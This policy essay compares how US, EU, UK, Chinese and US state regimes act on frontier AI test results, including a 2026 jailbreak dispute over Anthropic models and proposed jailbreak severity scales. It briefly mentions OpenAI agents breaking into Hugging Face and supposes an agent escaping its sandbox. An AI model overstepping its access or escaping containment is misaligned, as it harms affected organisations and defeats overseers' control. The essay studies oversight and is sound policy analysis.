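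The two sides negotiated a settlement. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless programming work. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June in a post on X. Both models returned the next day. Anthropic says the US centre tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

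The department may not have had the legal power it used. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, yet applied to all foreign nationals. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. The department could reply that a rival could train a copy on enough of those answers, which developers have complained about. The essay finds this unconvincing because the same rules exempt ordinary compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

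The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the department withdrew the controls a week later, much sooner than a court would normally rule on such a case. A right to sue is therefore of little use against an order that takes effect immediately. De Mooy adds that hospitals, universities and banks had no warning that they could suddenly lose a supplier they relied on. Developers and their customers need an appeal that is decided within days, and an official who can suspend the order until then.

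### No agreed scale for jailbreaks

The trouble in June arose partly because nobody had an accepted way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no common standard for deciding which findings to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. For ordinary software, security teams have for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate how serious a flaw is.

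Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond tools already available, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

How users of the scale combine the ratings will matter a great deal. Suppose each criterion is rated from 0 to 3. A famous trick that works first time but gives an attacker nothing new might score 0, 0, 3 and 3, for a total of 6. A secret, laborious method that greatly helps expert hackers with several kinds of attack might score 3, 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 5. A government that added up the ratings would treat the harmless trick as more urgent. It would do better to look at the first criterion alone and ignore jailbreaks that score zero on it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak from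 June would score zero.

A shared scale would also make disagreements easier to settle. Lutnick's department and Anthropic could have rated the same jailbreak separately, found the criterion they disagreed on and asked the US centre to test it. But companies are writing this scale, and a government that adopted it unchanged would let developers decide when it may interfere with their products. The testing body should at least score a set of past jailbreaks itself and check that the scale ranks them sensibly.

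### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public more slowly than it had planned. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and the science adviser had asked the company to stagger the release. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model for about 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't expected such tight limits. OpenAI complied but said publicly that such a process shouldn't become permanent.

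The government cleared GPT-5.6 for general launch on 8 July. By then it had been looking at the model for about six weeks, including a month of previews, although the executive order mentions up to 30 days. The order's framework didn't yet exist, so this broke no rule. But De Mooy cites the case as proof that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension or what happens when they end.

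The White House finalized its framework for voluntary AI safety tests in August. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the White House had given no details of its measures or of how it would report results. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) later reported that only participating companies would learn what the framework contained, and that nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the final version at the meeting where officials presented it.

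Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios was told that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a highly secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. The final version contained no process for publicly reporting incidents before release, even though OpenAI's agents had just broken into Hugging Face.

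Excluding open models is hard to justify on security grounds, since a government can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. They may be excluded because there is no practical way to restrict them. Spreading the review across several agencies brings in more expertise, but a developer that gets conflicting answers won't know which agency to follow.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the meetings wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Allied governments also knew little about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several unknowns, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which was the issue in the September dispute over AISI's access.

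### Whether this is licensing

A licensing system requires a company to get permission before it sells something. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration built one in the summer of 2026 without explicit authority from Congress. The government decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI could hardly treat a White House request as optional. The Center also warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor.

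The administration denies that the order creates a licensing scheme. When Trump signed it, his adviser David Sacks wrote that it "expressly forbids" any new licensing or permit scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). A month later another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). The text of the order supports them. Just Security adds that a permit scheme with no basis in existing or new law would soon fail in court.

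The government's conduct is harder to defend than the order. Approving a product's customers one at a time is very close to licensing, whatever the order's wording. However, the June letter is weaker evidence for the critics' claim that the administration punishes companies that refuse to cooperate, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A developer could fairly conclude that submitting to tests had provided no protection, and that conclusion may discourage voluntary testing more than any penalty for refusing.

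The dispute would be easier to settle if a developer declined a review, released a powerful model and suffered no consequences. Until that happens, the arrangement seems best described as informal licensing without the protections of formal licensing. A company applying to sell a new medicine, for example, knows what evidence it needs, who will judge it and where to appeal.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the administration on a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, accept independent audits and have a board committee review their progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. An auditor who found a serious problem could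 report it to the board but might have no public official to tell.

### What follows a bad result in Europe

After a bad test result, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to require a developer to meet obligations it has neglected. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the Union, the Commission can require measures to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

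The AI Office may talk to the developer before taking any of these steps. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end this way, because it spares both sides a long dispute. In the Fable 5 case, a binding promise to install a better filter could have replaced 19 days of suspension.

A developer that refuses, or that withholds information or access, faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million. The largest developers might accept a €600 million fine for a few months' lead over their rivals, so the power to restrict or recall a model is the stronger threat.

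Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The EU therefore gives developers the clearest route of appeal of the four regimes.

Lawyers can argue about what makes a concern "substantiated" under the European threshold. The Commission could make the threshold more precise by publishing examples, such as a model that repeatedly breaks into hardened networks without help and whose safeguards a red team can defeat within two weeks. It could then state the margin of error it will accept.

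Speed may be a bigger problem. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release but gave no reasons. In December, the Commission was still assessing written answers about the summer's incidents. A government facing an attack on hospitals can't wait months, but it should explain its orders to the developers it regulates.

### British influence without powers

AISI's results affect releases only when someone else acts on them, most obviously the developer. For example, AISI noted that its Zero Energy result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Such a finding makes it harder for OpenAI to lower the rating later, because the company would have to explain why it disagreed with a government test.

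Relying on a developer's own threshold works only while the developer keeps it. A company can rewrite its policy when a launch is at stake, and AISI could only object. The accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 describe many fixes made after government tests, but no launch that the testers stopped. AISI seems to have more influence over how well a developer protects a model than over whether it sells the model at all.

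Developers also want AISI's good opinion for their own purposes. On the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic cited AISI's testing of Fable 5 in its defence. A company that expects to need such evidence has a reason to submit its models and fix what the testers find. The same incentive could lead a company to quote only the favourable parts of a result, so AISI should publish a short statement whenever a developer uses its name.

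The British government warned organisations after the Zero Energy result, and it can also respond in other ways that need no new law. Ministries could refuse to buy a model with an unrepaired serious weakness, and regulators of banks and power companies could ask the businesses they supervise to do the same. Ministers could tie each step to a published AISI threshold now. Developers would then know the consequences of a bad result in Britain, but they would still decide whether to release the model.

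### China's assessment before release

China requires an official check before many AI services reach the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider tests the service and files the results with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model with their own questions before they accept the filing.

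Much of the Chinese threshold is public, unlike the American one. A technical document from 2024, which the government turned into a national standard in 2025, lists 31 risks and describes how providers should test for them. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions and draws at least 1,000 of them for a test, in which at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

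The last requirement is a good idea that other governments could copy, because it stops a provider from passing by making the model refuse everything. But a fixed pass mark is less strict if providers can retake the test. A service that gives acceptable answers 89% of the time has about a 17% chance of reaching 90% on one random sample of 1,000 questions. If the provider can draw three fresh samples and submit the best, the chance rises to about 43%.

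The standard focuses on a model's outputs, especially those involving politics, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy. It has no test like a cyber range, so a model could pass and still be able to break into a company's network. The Interim Measures also exempt models that their developers don't offer to the public in China, even though a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it.

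A provider whose filing fails will normally revise the model and try again. Chinese law allows people to challenge official decisions, but a company that will need the same office's approval for its next model has a strong reason not to. The Chinese system has the clearest pass marks of the four, and they mainly measure whether a model stays within the limits the state sets on speech.

### What the American states add

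Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models, but Congress has not. These laws mostly produce evidence, and none gives the state its own testing body.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. When they release a new model, they must summarise the results of these assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

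The law lets California punish a company for ignoring its own threshold, but not for choosing a bad one. The state could penalize a developer that promised to withhold a model if it reached a certain score and then released it anyway. It would be much harder to sue a developer whose framework set no score. The 15-day reporting period begins when a company discovers an incident, so the reporting duty also depends on how hard the company looks for incidents.

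New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of the same size. It shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them every year. The department supervises banks and already enforces a cybersecurity rule with a 72-hour reporting deadline, so it knows how to interpret such reports and judge their reliability.

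Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. It is much less useful if the developer can choose a lenient auditor, or if the auditor has no standard for judging the quality of the tests.

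All of these offices would find it hard to judge a technical report. California's emergency office has experience with earthquakes and wildfires, and attorneys general have staffs of lawyers. If a developer reported that an agent had left its sandbox but caused no harm, the office receiving the report would need someone to examine the logs and work out how close the agent had come to causing harm. New York's new office could hire such people, but it would compete for them with AISI and the developers. The states would do better to share a small technical team than to build three. They could also ask the US centre for help, but it had stopped publishing its reports and was short of staff.

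### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to Executive Order 14409 in October 2026. The first would separate the people who write the classified benchmark from the people who check it. At present the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Federation would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

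These laboratories would be more independent of developers than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. A laboratory might hesitate to call an important customer's benchmark poor. Congress could reduce the problem by funding the reviews separately and receiving a classified copy of each.

The Federation's second proposed change is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified for early access and object if the government turned it down. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Publishing criteria would cost very little and reveal no secrets about any model, so this is the easiest of the reforms to support.

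Both changes would leave open what the government may do about a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. A short time limit would make such a power safer. For example, a restriction could lapse after 14 days unless the government published its reasons and a testing body confirmed the danger. Officials could still act within hours, as they did in June, but they would have to produce evidence to keep the restriction in place.

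In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made a broader proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in development.

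Blocking training is harder to tie to a test result than blocking a release, because the finished model doesn't exist yet. Officials would have to rely on the previous model's scores or on tests of the new one at intervals during training. Tests during training are better evidence, and evaluators inside the company could run them. But a mistaken order could waste a very expensive training run, so the developer would need a quick appeal even more than Anthropic did in June.

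The waiting period would give testers more time than they usually have. A 60-day wait would let the team in the earlier illustration finish its six-week test and leave about two and a half weeks to repeat anything that went wrong.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because established developers can afford evaluators, lawyers and delays that might ruin a newcomer, and Anthropic would enter the new system with experience its competitors lack. In its June agreement with the government, Anthropic also offered computing power for official tests, staff to work alongside the testers, and evaluations and tools that officials could use on the whole industry, including its competitors.

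Sacks's charge doesn't show that the rules would be bad for the public. The plan would slow Anthropic's own models and let officials stop its training, which would be odd for a company to seek if it wanted only protection from rivals. Lawmakers could also reduce the danger by exempting companies whose models fall well below the frontier, having a public body write the tests, and funding official testing through a compulsory levy instead of gifts. Sacks's charge would be much weaker if Anthropic supported the plan with those changes, and somewhat stronger if it opposed them.
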